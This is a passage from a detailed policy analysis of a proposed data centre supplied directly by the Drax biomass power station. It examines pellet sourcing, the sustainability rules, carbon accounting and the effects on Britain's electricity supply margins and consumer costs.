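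Outside suppliers would therefore probably provide most of Phase 2's fuel. They already provide much of what the station burns. In the first half of 2026 the station generated 7.0 TWh, which should have taken about 3.6 million tonnes of pellets, but Drax reported that its own pellet business shipped only 1.5 million tonnes to the station. The rest must have come from other suppliers or from stock. If Drax's own mills supplied 2 million tonnes a year from 2027, the station would need about 3.4 million tonnes a year from elsewhere to cover both the contract and Phase 2. Judging by early 2026, that is less than other suppliers already deliver in a year.

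The contract will cut the station's fuel use by about 4.5 million tonnes a year from 2025's level, and Phase 2 would restore half of that, so it shouldn't require new mills if the existing ones stay open. But the cut begins in April 2027 and Phase 2 may not start until 2030, by which time some mills could have closed or found other customers. Drax's existing contracts with outside suppliers protect the supported output, but the company has announced no fuel contract for the data centre.

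The United States would probably be the main source of the extra wood. It provided 75% of the station's fuel in 2025, while Canada provided 12% and Latvia 11%. Biofuelwatch puts Canada's share at 25%, which equals the combined share of all countries other than the United States.

Canada's share of the station's supply is shrinking. Lesprom's *Drax to cease operations at Williams Lake pellet plant* reports that Drax decided to close its mill at Williams Lake, British Columbia, after nearby sawmills cut production or shut and Drax lost a bid for local wood. Drax has been reviewing the future of its other Canadian mills since February 2026, and had not finished by the end of July. Selling them would have little effect on the data centre's fuel supply, because the station is already reducing its use of their pellets.

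IET's *Drax power plant to stop burning Canadian wood pellets* reports that the station will stop taking pellets from British Columbia within a year, whereas Biofuelwatch and Stop Burning Trees describe an end to all Canadian sourcing. According to Biofuelwatch, about 37% of the Canadian pellets exported to the UK in 2025 came from British Columbia. If the same share applied to Drax, ending purchases from the province would remove about 0.33 million tonnes a year from its supply, and ending all Canadian purchases would remove 0.9 million. The station had been buying more from independent mills in eastern Canada, which more than offset a fall in supplies from Drax's own Canadian mills.

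The Tyee's *Why Humans Still Burn Logs for Power* (2026) argues that the move will make no practical difference, because Drax will buy its wood elsewhere and has not said it will burn less. This overlooks the large fall in burning that the 2027–2031 contract should bring, but the point about buying elsewhere is more persuasive for a data centre. If Canada dropped out and the other countries kept their relative shares, the United States would supply 85% of the fuel, or about 1.9 million of Phase 2's 2.3 million tonnes.

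The type of wood may change too. Sawmill and other industry residues made up 45% of the station's fuel in 2025, while low-grade logs and thinnings (trees removed to give others room) made up 49%. The supply of residues depends on how much timber sawmills cut, which a pellet buyer can do little to change, as was the case at Williams Lake. The extra fuel is therefore likely to contain a larger share of logs and thinnings than the 2025 fuel did, unless other buyers stop buying residues.

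A long PPA could matter more to the mills than the yearly tonnage. No support contract currently assures them that the station will keep buying their pellets after March 2031. Pippa Heylings, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Byline Times that projects like this could "lock in demand for wood pellet power generation", and Ernsting and Palgrave expect a data centre to prolong pellet burning for at least a decade. A 15-year contract for 900 MW would require about 61 million tonnes of pellets if the data centre drew the full amount continuously.

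Those pellets would not all be extra if other customers would otherwise have bought some of them. Drax already sells to Asia and sees aviation fuel as a possible market in the 2030s. Diverting pellets from such buyers would change where the wood is burned more than how much the mills produce.

Recent evidence suggests that mills respond to demand from the station, though. In February 2026 Drax gave lower fuel needs under the new contract as a reason not to invest in more capacity, including a paused mill at Longview in Washington State. In the first half of the year it also scheduled production in the US South around the station's generation, and made fewer pellets when the station needed less. A customer committed to taking 500 MW or more for 15 years would give Drax and its suppliers a reason to keep mills open, and possibly to look again at building new ones.

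## Checking the sustainability and carbon claims

Drax calls the electricity it makes from wood pellets renewable and low-carbon, and a tenant would want to say the same of its data centre. The renewable claim depends mainly on rules about where the wood comes from, while the low-carbon claim depends on an accounting convention and on what would have happened to the forests if nobody had cut them for fuel.

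### The rules from April 2027

The 2027–2031 contract has stricter sustainability rules than the two older support schemes. One rule limits supply-chain emissions, which come from harvesting, drying and transporting the wood. The limit is set in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that includes other greenhouse gases) per megajoule of electricity.

| Rule | Older schemes | 2027–2031 contract |
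|---|---|---|
| Woody biomass from sustainable sources | At least 70% | 100% |
| Supply-chain emissions | At most 55.6 g, then 50 g from April 2025 | At most 36.6 g |
| Wood from primary and old-growth forests | Can earn support if it meets the other rules | Can't earn support |
| Standard of audit | "Limited" assurance | "Reasonable" assurance |

Under limited assurance, an auditor reports only whether anything suggests that the figures are wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more testing and ends in an opinion that the figures are right. Shanks (2025) said in *Drax Group*, a written answer to Parliament, that the LCCC will be able to audit Drax's whole global supply chain and will receive data for each pellet mill.

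The new limits are less demanding for Drax than they seem. A limit of 36.6 g per megajoule is about 132 kg per megawatt-hour, and Drax reported 87 kg for 2025. Palgrave, in *Submission from Robert Palgrave on the draft Contracts for Difference (Miscellaneous Amendments)*, asked why the government would set a limit that required no change from Drax. DESNZ did not dispute his point and replied that the limit matched European rules. According to a Biofuelwatch submission published alongside his, the Sustainable Biomass Program, a scheme the industry set up, already certified more than 90% of Drax's supply. Raising the sustainable sourcing requirement from 70% to 100% may therefore change little either. The stricter audits could matter more, because Drax has a history of inaccurate reporting.

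If a consignment doesn't meet the rules, the LCCC can withhold the top-up on all the electricity generated from it. A shipload of 60,000 tonnes would generate about 115,000 MWh, so at a top-up of £82 per MWh Drax would lose around £9.5 million. It could also lose the contract for repeated material breaches.

### Wood burned for the data centre

Until March 2031, the main sustainability rule covers everything the station burns, as Drax told investors and Shanks told Parliament. When an MP asked specifically about data centres, Shanks (2026), in *Drax Power*, said the 100% requirement applies "regardless of the supply arrangements". This contradicts a warning from Ernsting and Palgrave in October 2025, shortly before Drax signed the contract, that wood burned for a data centre would be "entirely unregulated" without new legislation. It also contradicts a Byline Times report that the plan sidesteps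 all the sustainability standards.

The critics have a better case on primary forests, which people have barely disturbed, and old-growth forests, where the trees are very old. Both Pocklington and Shanks describe the new rule as excluding this wood from support payments, which is weaker than a ban on burning it. Biofuelwatch, which campaigns against the wood's use, accepts that burning it doesn't breach Britain's existing sustainability standards. Unless the new contract defines "sustainable" more tightly, Drax could burn it for a customer whose electricity earns no support payments.

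The Low Carbon Contracts Company published the agreement and its standard terms on 1 December 2025, according to its *Guidance and Publications* page. A tenant's lawyers should check whether the clause on primary forests sets a condition for payment or prohibits the fuel, and how Drax must allocate pellets between customers. Pellets from different suppliers mix in the station's stores, so Drax might be able to assign the excluded wood to the data centre on paper.

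The gap may be small in practice, because Drax plans to stop burning pellets from British Columbia, which have caused most of the controversy over old-growth wood.

If power for the data centre earns no top-up, burning one shipload of non-compliant biomass to supply it might cost Drax nothing. The main deterrent would be the risk of losing the whole contract after repeated breaches.

The contract's rules end after March 2031. Drax told MPs in evidence that three things constrain its sourcing: UK law, including the terms of its support schemes; the law of the country where the wood grows; and its own sourcing policy (quoted in Biofuelwatch, 2026). Without a support scheme, UK timber regulations would still prohibit illegally harvested wood, but Drax could change its own policy at any time.

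The government may fill part of this gap. DESNZ promised a common framework of sustainability criteria for biomass, and according to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords said in December 2025 that the department was consulting on them. The framework would help here only if it were binding on unsubsidised power stations. A tenant could get similar protection by writing the 2027–2031 rules into its PPA, along with the right to audit the mills itself and to refuse to pay for power from wood that breaks those rules.

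### Drax's sourcing record

In 2022 the BBC's *Panorama* reported that Drax was using wood from primary forests in British Columbia. Ofgem opened an investigation the following year and finished it in August 2024. According to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2025), Ofgem found that Drax had complied with the sustainability standards but had failed to report its data accurately. Drax paid £25 million in redress.

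The errors concerned "profiling" data, which describe the kind of wood in a consignment and the kind of forest it came from. Ofgem reviewed reports by the accountants KPMG and more than 3,000 other documents, and found no evidence that Drax had received subsidy it wasn't entitled to. It also made Drax pay for an independent audit of its 2023–24 data. Shanks welcomed the audit in a letter to Ofgem, but asked the regulator to be more open about its view of Drax's reporting after the period it had investigated.

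Ofgem's finding counts against claims that Drax took subsidies unlawfully. It is weaker evidence that the wood was environmentally harmless, because the standards allowed wood from primary forests. Biofuelwatch says its research with two Canadian groups found that Drax routinely took whole logs from primary and old-growth logging sites throughout 2023. It also cites a BBC report from February 2025 that Drax was still burning wood from primary forests and misreporting its data. At an employment tribunal in 2025, a former employee alleged that Drax had withheld information from Ofgem, but Ofgem has not reopened its case.

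The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, also investigated some of Drax's past statements about sourcing and whether its annual reports for 2021 to 2023 complied with the rules. In July 2026 Drax announced that the FCA had closed the case without taking action. This removes a serious risk for Drax and its partners, but it isn't a ruling that every statement was accurate. Anyone relying on the cross-party letter of February 2026, which cited internal emails, should take this later outcome into account.

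Pollution from the pellet mills falls largely outside these rules. Biofuelwatch's *Open Letter to data centre companies* (2026), signed by 78 organisations, cites Land and Climate Review's count of more than 18,000 breaches of environmental limits by Drax in the United States. Drax has also paid $2.7 million in fines in Mississippi. When Palgrave asked whether breaches like these put Drax outside the support rules, DESNZ answered by describing the ban on illegally harvested timber. A shipment can therefore count as fully sustainable even if the mill that made it broke its air pollution permit.

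### Why the chimney counts as zero

When loggers cut down a tree, UN rules for national greenhouse gas accounts treat its carbon as a loss from the land in the country where it grew. If the country that burned the wood counted the carbon again, the world total would be too high. Britain therefore counts carbon dioxide from Drax's chimneys as zero and reports the actual quantity separately, outside its total.

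Biofuelwatch calls this accounting rule a loophole. The rule is a reasonable way to add up the world's emissions, provided that every country measures its forests properly, but it does not show that burning wood is harmless. It also lets an importing country cut its official emissions by moving them into another country's accounts, where there may be no pressure to reduce them. The United States, where most of the station's wood grows, has left the Paris Agreement, so it has no commitment under that agreement to make up for the carbon its forests lose.

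Drax's estimate of its climate benefit depends on the accounting convention. Drax says it will save about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the 2027–2031 contract by displacing higher-carbon power stations. Generating the electricity supported by the contract would release about 22 million tonnes from the chimneys over the same four years.

The UK Emissions Trading Scheme also counts biomass emissions as zero, so Drax doesn't have to buy allowances for them. If that changed and allowances cost £50 per tonne, Phase 2's power would cost an extra £46 per megawatt-hour, or about £200 million a year at full use. A PPA price of £120 would have to rise to £166 to cover this. Biofuelwatch told the House of Lords in 2025 that the risk of such a change would put off investors looking for green electricity. A tenant signing for 15 years should at least settle who would pay for the allowances.

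### How soon the carbon returns

Each megawatt-hour from Drax releases about 0.91 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the chimney and 0.09 tonnes in the supply chain. Gas power releases roughly 0.4 tonnes, including the emissions from producing the gas. For wood to match gas, about two-thirds of the chimney carbon must either return to the forest or be carbon that would have reached the atmosphere anyway. How soon that happens depends on the type of wood and what would have happened to it if Drax had not burned it.

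Carbon claims are easiest to support for sawmill residues. If nobody bought sawdust for pellets, much of it would rot or be burned within a few years, so using it as fuel adds little carbon to the air in the long run. The benefit is smaller if a board factory would have bought the sawdust and now has to use fresh wood. The claims are harder to support for wood from trees cut for fuel, because a living tree would have kept its carbon and gone on growing, perhaps for decades.

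In 2018, John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues simulated power stations switching from coal to wood from forests in the eastern United States, using data on how quickly those forests grow. Wood released more carbon dioxide than coal at first, because burning and processing it is less efficient. After a clear-cut, regrowth took between 44 and 104 years to offset the extra emissions, depending on the type of forest, and only if the land remained forest. Replacing a natural hardwood forest with fast-growing pine made the result worse, because a plantation stores less carbon.

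Stephen Prisley and other forest researchers replied that this didn't resemble the real pellet trade. Landowners usually cut trees for timber, which earns them much more, and sell the tops, thin trunks and crooked logs to pellet mills. This is a good objection to using 44 to 104 years as an estimate for all of Drax's fuel, but it doesn't apply where pellet demand leads someone to cut more trees. Britain has also closed its coal plants, and the carbon payback time for wood is longer when it is compared with a cleaner source than coal.

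In 2021, Thomas Buchholz, John Gunn and Benktesh Sharma modelled a case closer to Drax's supply: three pellet mills in the southern United States that took wood mainly from thinning privately owned pine plantations, plus some sawmill residues. They compared emissions from the resulting electricity with those from the British grid's 2018 mix of sources and its expected 2025 mix. The pellets didn't break even with either mix within the 40 years modelled. Pellets made from 50% sawmill residues didn't either.

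That result assumes that pellet demand causes the thinning. If owners would have thinned their plantations anyway, to help the remaining trees grow or to supply a paper mill, the pellets are responsible for much less of the lost carbon. Thinning is common practice, so the assumption won't hold everywhere. But several southern paper mills have closed since the study, leaving pellet mills as the main buyer of small trees in some places, so the assumption is more plausible now than it was in 2021.

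The best case for pellets comes from economics. In 2020, Alice Favero, Adam Daigneault and Brent Sohngen used a model of the world's timber markets to estimate how landowners would respond to higher demand for wood energy. In the model, landowners planted more trees and managed forests more intensively, and the world's forests stored more carbon than they would have without the extra demand. Some natural forest also became managed forest, which could harm wildlife.

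Critics of this approach point out that landowners in the model foresee demand many decades ahead. That assumption fits the data centre poorly, because a pine planted when Phase 2 opened could take 25 years or more to reach timber size, and a 15-year PPA would have ended by then. Owners might expect another buyer, but one power station with no support contract after 2031 gives them little reason to plant.

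In some places forest growth isn't keeping up with the harvest. Biofuelwatch reports that the forests of Latvia, one of the station's smaller sources, began to release more greenhouse gases than they absorbed in 2022, and quotes the Latvian government as saying that the harvesting rate was the most important factor. In the American South, which provides far more of the fuel, growth has generally exceeded harvesting, but this doesn't show that using pellets is carbon-neutral, because the forests might have stored even more carbon without the demand for pellets.

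The low-carbon claim is fairly strong for residues but much weaker for logs and thinnings, which already make up about half the station's fuel and would probably make up a larger share of the data centre's fuel. On this evidence, much of the carbon dioxide released for Phase 2 would still be in the atmosphere in 2050, when Britain is supposed to reach net zero. More than 500 scientists warned world leaders in 2021 that burning wood would increase warming "for decades to centuries". That warning is reasonable for whole trees cut for fuel, but not for sawdust.

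### What a tenant could claim

Most large companies report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of voluntary standards. Emissions from electricity they buy go into "Scope 2", and those from producing the fuel go into "Scope 3". Carbon dioxide from burning biomass goes on a separate line, outside the scopes. A tenant that took all of Phase 2's power directly from Drax could report roughly the following for a year at full use.

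| Entry | Amount | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 2 | Small | Methane and nitrous oxide from burning the wood |
| Scope 3 | Just under 0.4 million tonnes | Harvesting, drying and transport |
| Outside the scopes | 4.0 million tonnes | Carbon dioxide from the chimneys |

A customer connected directly to a generator can generally use that generator's emissions figure, as long as the generator hasn't sold the renewable certificates for the same electricity to someone else. The tenant could therefore announce very low Scope 2 emissions within the rules. It couldn't honestly call the data centre zero-carbon without mentioning the third line, which is by far the largest.

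Power imported from the grid during breakdowns and overhauls would need its own certificates, or the tenant would have to report the grid's emissions for it.

In October 2025 the Protocol proposed stricter rules for Scope 2. Companies would have to match their renewable purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from generators that could plausibly deliver to them. The changes would favour direct supply over ordinary certificates, because electricity supplied by cable from a running power station easily meets both requirements.

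The proposal would also let companies claim no more than their share of electricity from plants that the public pays for, which might include output earning a CfD top-up. If the government let the data centre's electricity count towards the supported volume, the tenant's claim to it would be doubtful. Keeping the data centre outside the support scheme would protect both the tenant's claim and bill payers.

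None of these rules require a check on whether the forest recovers. To defend its choice of power, a technology company would need to publish what kind of wood it paid for and where the wood came from. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds was among the organisations that signed Biofuelwatch's letter, so the tenant should expect questions about forest recovery from well beyond specialist campaign groups.

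### Official policy on biomass without capture

The government says unabated biomass is not a long-term solution. In February 2025, its independent adviser, the Climate Change Committee (CCC), published advice on the Seventh Carbon Budget. The CCC saw no role for large-scale unabated biomass running at high load factors after the existing contracts end in 2027, and recommended that the government not extend contracts on those terms.

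Byline Times dates this advice to February 2026 and says the CCC wanted all large plants without carbon capture to shut down after 2027. The CCC's wording allows for a plant that runs occasionally. DESNZ relied on that distinction when a House of Lords committee asked it to justify the new contract, replying that Drax would be supported at a load factor of only 27%.

Direct supply would undermine that defence. A unit supplying a constant 500 MW would run at a load factor of about 78%, and the station as a whole could run well above 27%. A private PPA isn't a government contract, so signing one wouldn't strictly go against the CCC's recommendation. But ministers would have to give permission before March 2031, and by doing so they would approve what the CCC advised against.

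In February 2025 the government also announced an independent review of how greenhouse gas removals, including large-scale BECCS, could help reach net zero and keep electricity supplies secure up to 2050. BECCS could in principle make the station carbon-negative, because growing trees take carbon dioxide out of the air and the station would capture it when the wood was burned and store it underground. Whether it did would depend on how much of the gas the equipment captured, and on the same questions about forests that apply to burning wood without carbon capture.

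Drax announced its BECCS plan in 2019 and meant to be carbon-negative as a company by 2030. It received planning permission for the equipment at the station in January 2024 but has since moved its investment elsewhere. In December 2025 Gardiner said the project needed the right government support, including a business model and a regional network to transport and store the carbon dioxide. DESNZ told Byline Times that it had made no final decision on large-scale BECCS and that any support must be good value for taxpayers. The 2027–2031 contract doesn't require Drax to capture anything. Argus Media reported that the government agreed to it mainly because of security of supply and cost, rather than the prospect of BECCS.

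### Whether a long PPA would help carbon capture

Drax says a data centre could complement its BECCS plans, and the claim has some merit. Capture equipment is expensive to build, so it needs to run most of the time. At a load factor of 27%, the construction cost per tonne captured would be nearly three times as high as at 78%. A data centre would keep a unit running steadily, and its payments could keep the station open until a pipeline was ready. According to the Subsidy Advice Unit, DESNZ similarly argues that even a short closure would break up the pellet supply chain and make it hard to restart in time.

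But capture uses a lot of energy, which reduces the electricity the unit can sell. If the capture equipment used a quarter of one unit's output, the unit would have about 484 MW left, less than Phase 2 needs. Drax would have to run a second unit or import the difference. Fitting the equipment would also take the unit out of service for months, and the work could be harder to arrange if the PPA didn't allow for the outage.

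The PPA could also reduce Drax's need for BECCS. A government contract for capture is one of the few ways the station could secure an income after March 2031. With a 15-year contract from a data centre, Drax could stay open without capturing any carbon, and the government would lose some of its power to insist on capture. A tenant would have little reason to pay extra for capture if it could already report Scope 2 emissions close to zero under the reporting rules.

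The effect therefore depends on the PPA's terms. The PPA could let Drax take units out of service to install capture equipment, set a price for power after capture begins, and allow either side to end the contract if capture has not started by an agreed date. Without terms like these, a long PPA would more likely delay capture than bring it forward.

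## Judging the effect on Britain's electricity supply

Drax will have plenty of electricity to spare over a year, but perhaps none on a windless January evening. The 2027–2031 contract supports enough output for about 2,400 hours a year at full power. If Drax saves those hours for when the country most needs electricity, a constant 500 MW load would compete with the public supply for about a quarter of its energy, and almost all the risk to security of supply comes from that share. The other three-quarters would come from units that would otherwise stand idle.

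### The evening peak

The table shows how much power the station could send to the rest of Britain at peak. The chance of each outcome is based on an average unplanned outage rate of 8% per unit, from Baringa's *Value for money assessment of the low-carbon dispatchable CfD* (2025), which Drax commissioned. The calculation assumes that units fail independently and that Drax overhauls them in summer.

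| Units available | Chance | Station output | Left after a 500 MW load | Left after a 1 GW load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 72% | 2,580 MW | 2,080 MW | 1,580 MW |
| Three | 25% | 1,935 MW | 1,435 MW | 935 MW |
| Two | 3% | 1,290 MW | 790 MW | 290 MW |

The 1 GW column includes the 100 MW of Phase 1, but the 500 MW column does not. Phase 1 takes the same amount of electricity out of the national supply whichever side of the meter it is on.

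A data centre that must receive 500 MW in all conditions would reduce the station's derated capacity from 2.2 GW to 1.7 GW. The reduction is the full 500 MW, slightly more than the derated value of 500 MW of plant, because the computers draw power whether or not the units are working. If Drax isolated a whole unit for the data centre, the public would lose its full 645 MW, or about 570 MW at Baringa's 88% derating.

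The usual benchmark is NESO's winter margin, the spare capacity it expects at peak demand after allowing for breakdowns. NESO's *Winter Watch* (2026) puts the margin at 5.9 GW for the winter of 2026/27, or 9.5% above peak demand. That implies a peak of about 62 GW. The 45 GW peak used earlier covers only demand on the transmission network, while NESO's figure presumably also includes demand met by small local generators. A 500 MW load would use about a twelfth of the margin, and a 1 GW load about a sixth.

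Britain's margin was 5.2 GW in the winter of 2024/25 and 6.1 GW the year after, according to the UK Government's *Statutory Security of Supply Report 2025* (2025). The 5.4 GW left after Phase 2 would fall between them. These comparisons are loose because the method of assessment has since changed. In June 2026 NESO's estimate for the coming winter was only 5.5 GW, as Drax's *NESO forecasts adequate but lower supply margins this winter* (2026) reported. NESO attributes the later increase to a better method, and that change moved the margin by nearly as much as Phase 2 would.

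A seasonal margin also doesn't show how tight supply can get on individual days. On the evening of 8 November 2026, NESO asked the market for more capacity because it expected to be 1,388 MW short of its desired reserve the next morning. EconoTimes' *Britain Seeks Extra Power Capacity as Its Grid Reserve Margin Narrows* (2026) reports that a later notice reduced the expected shortfall to 500 MW. If Phase 2 had been running and nothing else had changed, that reduced shortfall would have been 1,000 MW.

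Such notices are a normal part of running the system, and NESO was not warning of blackouts. But the episode shows that 500 MW can be a large amount on a particular morning, even when supply looks comfortable for the winter as a whole.

### What could replace 500 MW

Gas is the most likely replacement. According to the Subsidy Advice Unit, DESNZ modelled Drax's closure and found that unabated gas plants would take over most of its flexible generation, with imports filling the remaining gaps. Existing gas plants can do this only if they have spare capacity at peak demand. New ones take years to build, and Shanks told Parliament that relying on them to replace Drax between 2027 and 2031 would carry significant risks.

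Fuel for them should be less of a problem. A 500 MW gas plant at 50% efficiency would burn about 2.2 million cubic metres of gas a day. EconoTimes' *Britain Expected to Be a Net Power Importer* (2026) gives this winter's supply capability as 592 million cubic metres a day, against peak demand of 493 million. Price is the greater worry. Shehadi's *UK power supply forecasts warn of 'tight winter days' as costs soar* (2026) reported in October that month-ahead gas prices had risen about 180% since the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

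Batteries could replace 500 MW for an evening, but not for a week of low wind. Four hours would take 2,000 MWh of storage, which a few large battery sites could provide, while seven days would take 84,000 MWh. Drax can run for much longer than batteries because of its fuel store. Baringa puts the store's usable maximum at 1 million tonnes of pellets and its minimum at 300,000 tonnes. The 700,000 tonnes between them would keep all four units at full power for about three weeks.

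Imports are harder to judge. NESO expects them to be available when Britain needs them this winter. But in *The UK's Clean Power Mission*, a report for the climate think tank E3G, Elks, O'Hagan and colleagues (2025) point out that cold, dark evenings strain Britain's neighbours too. In their modelling, imports and exports roughly balance at those times. More cables between countries would help when one is short of power and another isn't, but they would help little when the weather is cold and still across all of north-west Europe.

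The data centre itself is the fourth option, and perhaps the best. If it cut its load by 40%, as the small London test cluster did, 200 MW would go back to the grid. If it switched entirely to its own backup generators, the station could export its full 2,580 MW. The unit serving the data centre would also be more useful at short notice than an idle one, because it would already be running and Drax can start only one cold unit every three hours, according to the operating limits in the Baringa study.

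A tenant is unlikely to offer to switch off for the electricity price alone. Phase 2 would cost about £10 billion by Brookfield's estimate. If that investment lasted five years on average, it would cost around £460 for every megawatt-hour the data centre used, so switching off would make sense only when power was extremely expensive. The government would therefore need to make its permission conditional on the data centre switching off when NESO tells it to.

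### Comparing four baselines

Suppose demand in the rest of Britain is 46,000 MW one evening, other power stations can supply 45,000 MW, and Drax can supply 2,580 MW. The country then has 1,580 MW to spare. A 500 MW data centre would reduce this to 1,080 MW whether it was in Slough or next to Drax, on the station's side of the meter, because the total load and the power stations available would be the same.

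The choice of baseline changes it a great deal.

| Case | Drax capacity | Data centre load | Left for everyone else at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| To March 2031: no data centre | 2,580 MW | None | 2,580 MW |
| To March 2031: data centre on the grid elsewhere | 2,580 MW | 500 MW | 2,080 MW |
| To March 2031: direct supply | 2,580 MW | 500 MW | 2,080 MW |
| After 2031: Drax closed, no data centre | None | None | None |
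| After 2031: Drax closed, data centre on the grid elsewhere | None | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW short |
| After 2031: data centre keeps four units open | 2,580 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,580 MW |
| After 2031: data centre keeps two units open | 1,290 MW | 1,000 MW | 290 MW |

Until March 2031 the contract keeps the station open with or without the data centre, so the data centre can only reduce the electricity left for others. Drax can fairly reply that a data centre anywhere in Britain would do the same. That reply holds if the tenant would otherwise have built in Britain during the same years. But if direct supply is what lets the data centre open before 2031, as the partners hope, the right comparison is with no data centre, and the public supply has 500 MW less than it would have had.

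Drax has a better argument after 2031. If the station would otherwise close, a data centre that kept all four units open would leave the rest of Britain with 1,580 MW it wouldn't have had. Compared with closing Drax and building the same data centre elsewhere, the gain is the full 2,580 MW.

But a private PPA wouldn't oblige Drax to keep four units open. Two working units can supply a gigawatt, and closing the other two would save money. The grid would then gain 290 MW on evenings when both remaining units were working, and the site would need to import 355 MW if one of them tripped. Any claim that the data centre protects national supply after 2031 should therefore come with a commitment to keep a stated amount of extra capacity available.

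Supplying the data centre directly could also be an expensive way to keep the power station open. Even excluding the Renewables Obligation, a tenant taking 900 MW directly would avoid roughly £100 million to £190 million a year in nuclear, CfD and Feed-in Tariff levies at 2025–26 rates. Buying 1,580 MW in the Capacity Market at recent prices of £27 to £60 per kilowatt would cost £43 million to £95 million a year. The comparison counts against Drax only if the tenant would otherwise have paid those levies in Britain, but it suggests that ministers should ask what the alternative would cost before accepting this argument for direct supply.

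### Why location still matters

The national calculation assumes that power can go wherever people need it. In windy hours, the transmission lines to the south are often full, so Drax is a better place than Slough for a large load. But a grid-connected data centre at Drax would have the same advantage.

Under direct supply, the tenant's contract would give it first claim on the power. A fixed PPA price would also shield the tenant from the price spikes that normally lead large customers to use less. At a market price of £1,000 per megawatt-hour, Drax would have a strong reason to buy power back from its tenant, but it could do so only if the PPA allowed it.

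The last difference would appear if supply ran so short that NESO told the network companies to disconnect some customers, usually area by area. A data centre supplied directly by the power station might keep running while nearby homes lost power. Few people would accept a station built up with public support serving a private customer during a blackout. The grid rules can also require large sites to reduce demand, but the parties should settle in advance how those rules apply to this one.

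### What NESO advised about Drax

NESO's advice on Drax is the main official evidence that the station matters to security of supply, but only a short summary is public. NESO (2025) examined what would happen between 2027 and 2031 if Drax and the smaller Lynemouth plant, which it treated as 2.9 GW of capacity combined, lost their support in 2027. It found that supply without them would not be secure in scenarios with additional losses. Other options could replace them, but with a greater risk of not being delivered.

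The summary's condition about additional losses implies that Britain could have managed without large biomass plants if everything else had gone to plan. The biomass was insurance against further trouble, such as another big plant closing early. The summary also concerns the loss of 2.9 GW, about six times the 500 MW that Phase 2 would take, so it can't show whether Britain can spare the smaller amount.

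The full advice, dated 15 January 2025, might settle the question. NESO's *Request for Information* (2025) shows that NESO refused to release it that March, mainly because disclosure could have affected negotiations with Drax and Lynemouth. In May, after an internal review, NESO (2025) upheld the refusal. Drax has since signed its contract and Lynemouth has agreed a price, so that reason is now much weaker. Before deciding on direct supply, the government could publish the part on how large a loss the system could bear, or ask NESO to repeat the analysis with 500 MW removed.

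### The Baringa study

Drax often cites the finding that its contract will save consumers £1.6 billion to £3.1 billion. The figure comes from Baringa and covers the full four years. An overview of the contract by Drax (2025) once describes it as a yearly saving, which overstates the saving fourfold, but also describes it correctly elsewhere.

Baringa simulated the European electricity market twice, once with Drax operating under the contract and once with all four units closed after March 2027. It then calculated top-up payments and the effect on Capacity Market auctions separately. The results for its main case, in 2023 prices, are as follows.

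| Effect of keeping Drax, April 2027 to March 2031 | Saving or cost to consumers |
|---|---|
| Lower wholesale electricity prices | Saves £1.81 billion |
| Top-ups to Drax | Cost £1.85 billion |
| Larger top-ups to other CfD generators, because market prices are lower | Cost £0.39 billion |
| Cheaper Capacity Market auctions | Save about £2.69 billion |
| Total | Saves about £2.27 billion |

Without the last saving, the contract costs consumers £0.43 billion more than it saves. On the figures that Drax itself paid for, then, the station's electricity is poor value for money. Its main benefit is being available at peak, and a data centre would take that availability.

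The auction saving is large because every successful bidder receives the same price per kilowatt. Baringa assumed that the government could buy 2.64 GW less with Drax and Lynemouth under contract, and estimated that this would lower the price by £16 to £26 per kilowatt. Across the remaining capacity of about 41 GW, that reduction would be worth £640 million to £1,030 million a year.

Most of that is money consumers keep instead of paying to other power station owners. It lowers bills, but it doesn't mean that Britain avoids spending billions on fuel and equipment. The same is true of lower wholesale prices. The study also attributes to Drax the combined auction effect of Drax and Lynemouth, although Lynemouth makes up about a seventh of the total.

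DESNZ reached a smaller figure. Its analysis, which Shanks sent to a committee of MPs (*Drax Analysis*, 2025), set £2.55 billion of auction savings against £1.88 billion of subsidy. The difference works out at the £170 million a year that ministers quoted. The department left out the wholesale market, but it agreed with Baringa that the case depends on the auctions, and it warned that bidders' behaviour could raise or lower the saving.

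Baringa lists several limits to its work. It didn't add replacement plants to the simulation without Drax, so it probably overstates how much Drax lowers wholesale prices, although it expects the error to be small. It may understate the station's value in other ways, because it assumed that units break down 15% of the time, nearly twice their historical rate, and left out services such as voltage control that Drax provides.

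The assumption that the station would close is the most important one here. If a tenant would pay to keep part of the station open, both this assumption and the government's case for the subsidy look less certain, and the saving from the contract would be smaller.

### If 500 MW leaves the public supply

Baringa's figures allow a rough estimate, although it didn't model a data centre. The main auctions for 2028–29 and 2029–30 have already taken place, and on the usual timetable the auction for 2030–31 will follow in early 2027. If the government expected to release the 500 MW and added it to the target for that auction, scaling Baringa's estimate gives a price rise of about £3 to £5 per kilowatt. Consumers would pay £125 million to £200 million more for that year.

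The government could instead wait and buy the capacity in the smaller auction held a year ahead of delivery. At £27 to £60 per kilowatt, 500 MW would cost £14 million to £30 million, plus the added cost of paying a higher price for the other capacity bought in that auction. Waiting looks cheaper, but few new plants can be ready in a year, so the government would be relying on the owners of old plants to bid.

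A data centre of the same size on the public grid would cause the same shortage, but it would help pay the cost through its electricity bill.

The lost energy matters much less. If the supported volume fell in proportion to the released capacity, the public would lose 1.2 TWh of electricity a year. Using Baringa's averages, wholesale costs would rise by about £91 million and top-up payments to Drax and other generators would fall by about £112 million. Consumers would pay slightly less overall, provided the top-up payments did fall.

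Higher gas prices could reverse that. When Baringa tested a case with one year of gas prices at 2022 levels, the total saving from keeping Drax rose to between £2.5 billion and £4 billion, because Drax displaced more expensive gas and imports. Since gas prices have risen this year, the government should test its decision against that case as well as the central one.

### Studies in which Britain manages without Drax

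Two think-tank reports argue that Britain can reach its 2030 target for clean power with little or no wood-fired electricity from Drax. They answer different questions from Baringa's study, although they are often contrasted with it.

Mayo (2024), in *A low-biomass clean power system for the UK is achievable*, took one of NESO's scenarios for 2030 and removed 2 GW of biomass capacity, leaving the equivalent of one Drax unit and some small plants. All other generating capacity stayed the same. Biomass output fell by about 10 TWh, of which extra imports replaced 6.9 TWh and gas replaced 2.9 TWh, a 14% increase in gas generation. Britain still exported more electricity than it imported over the year.

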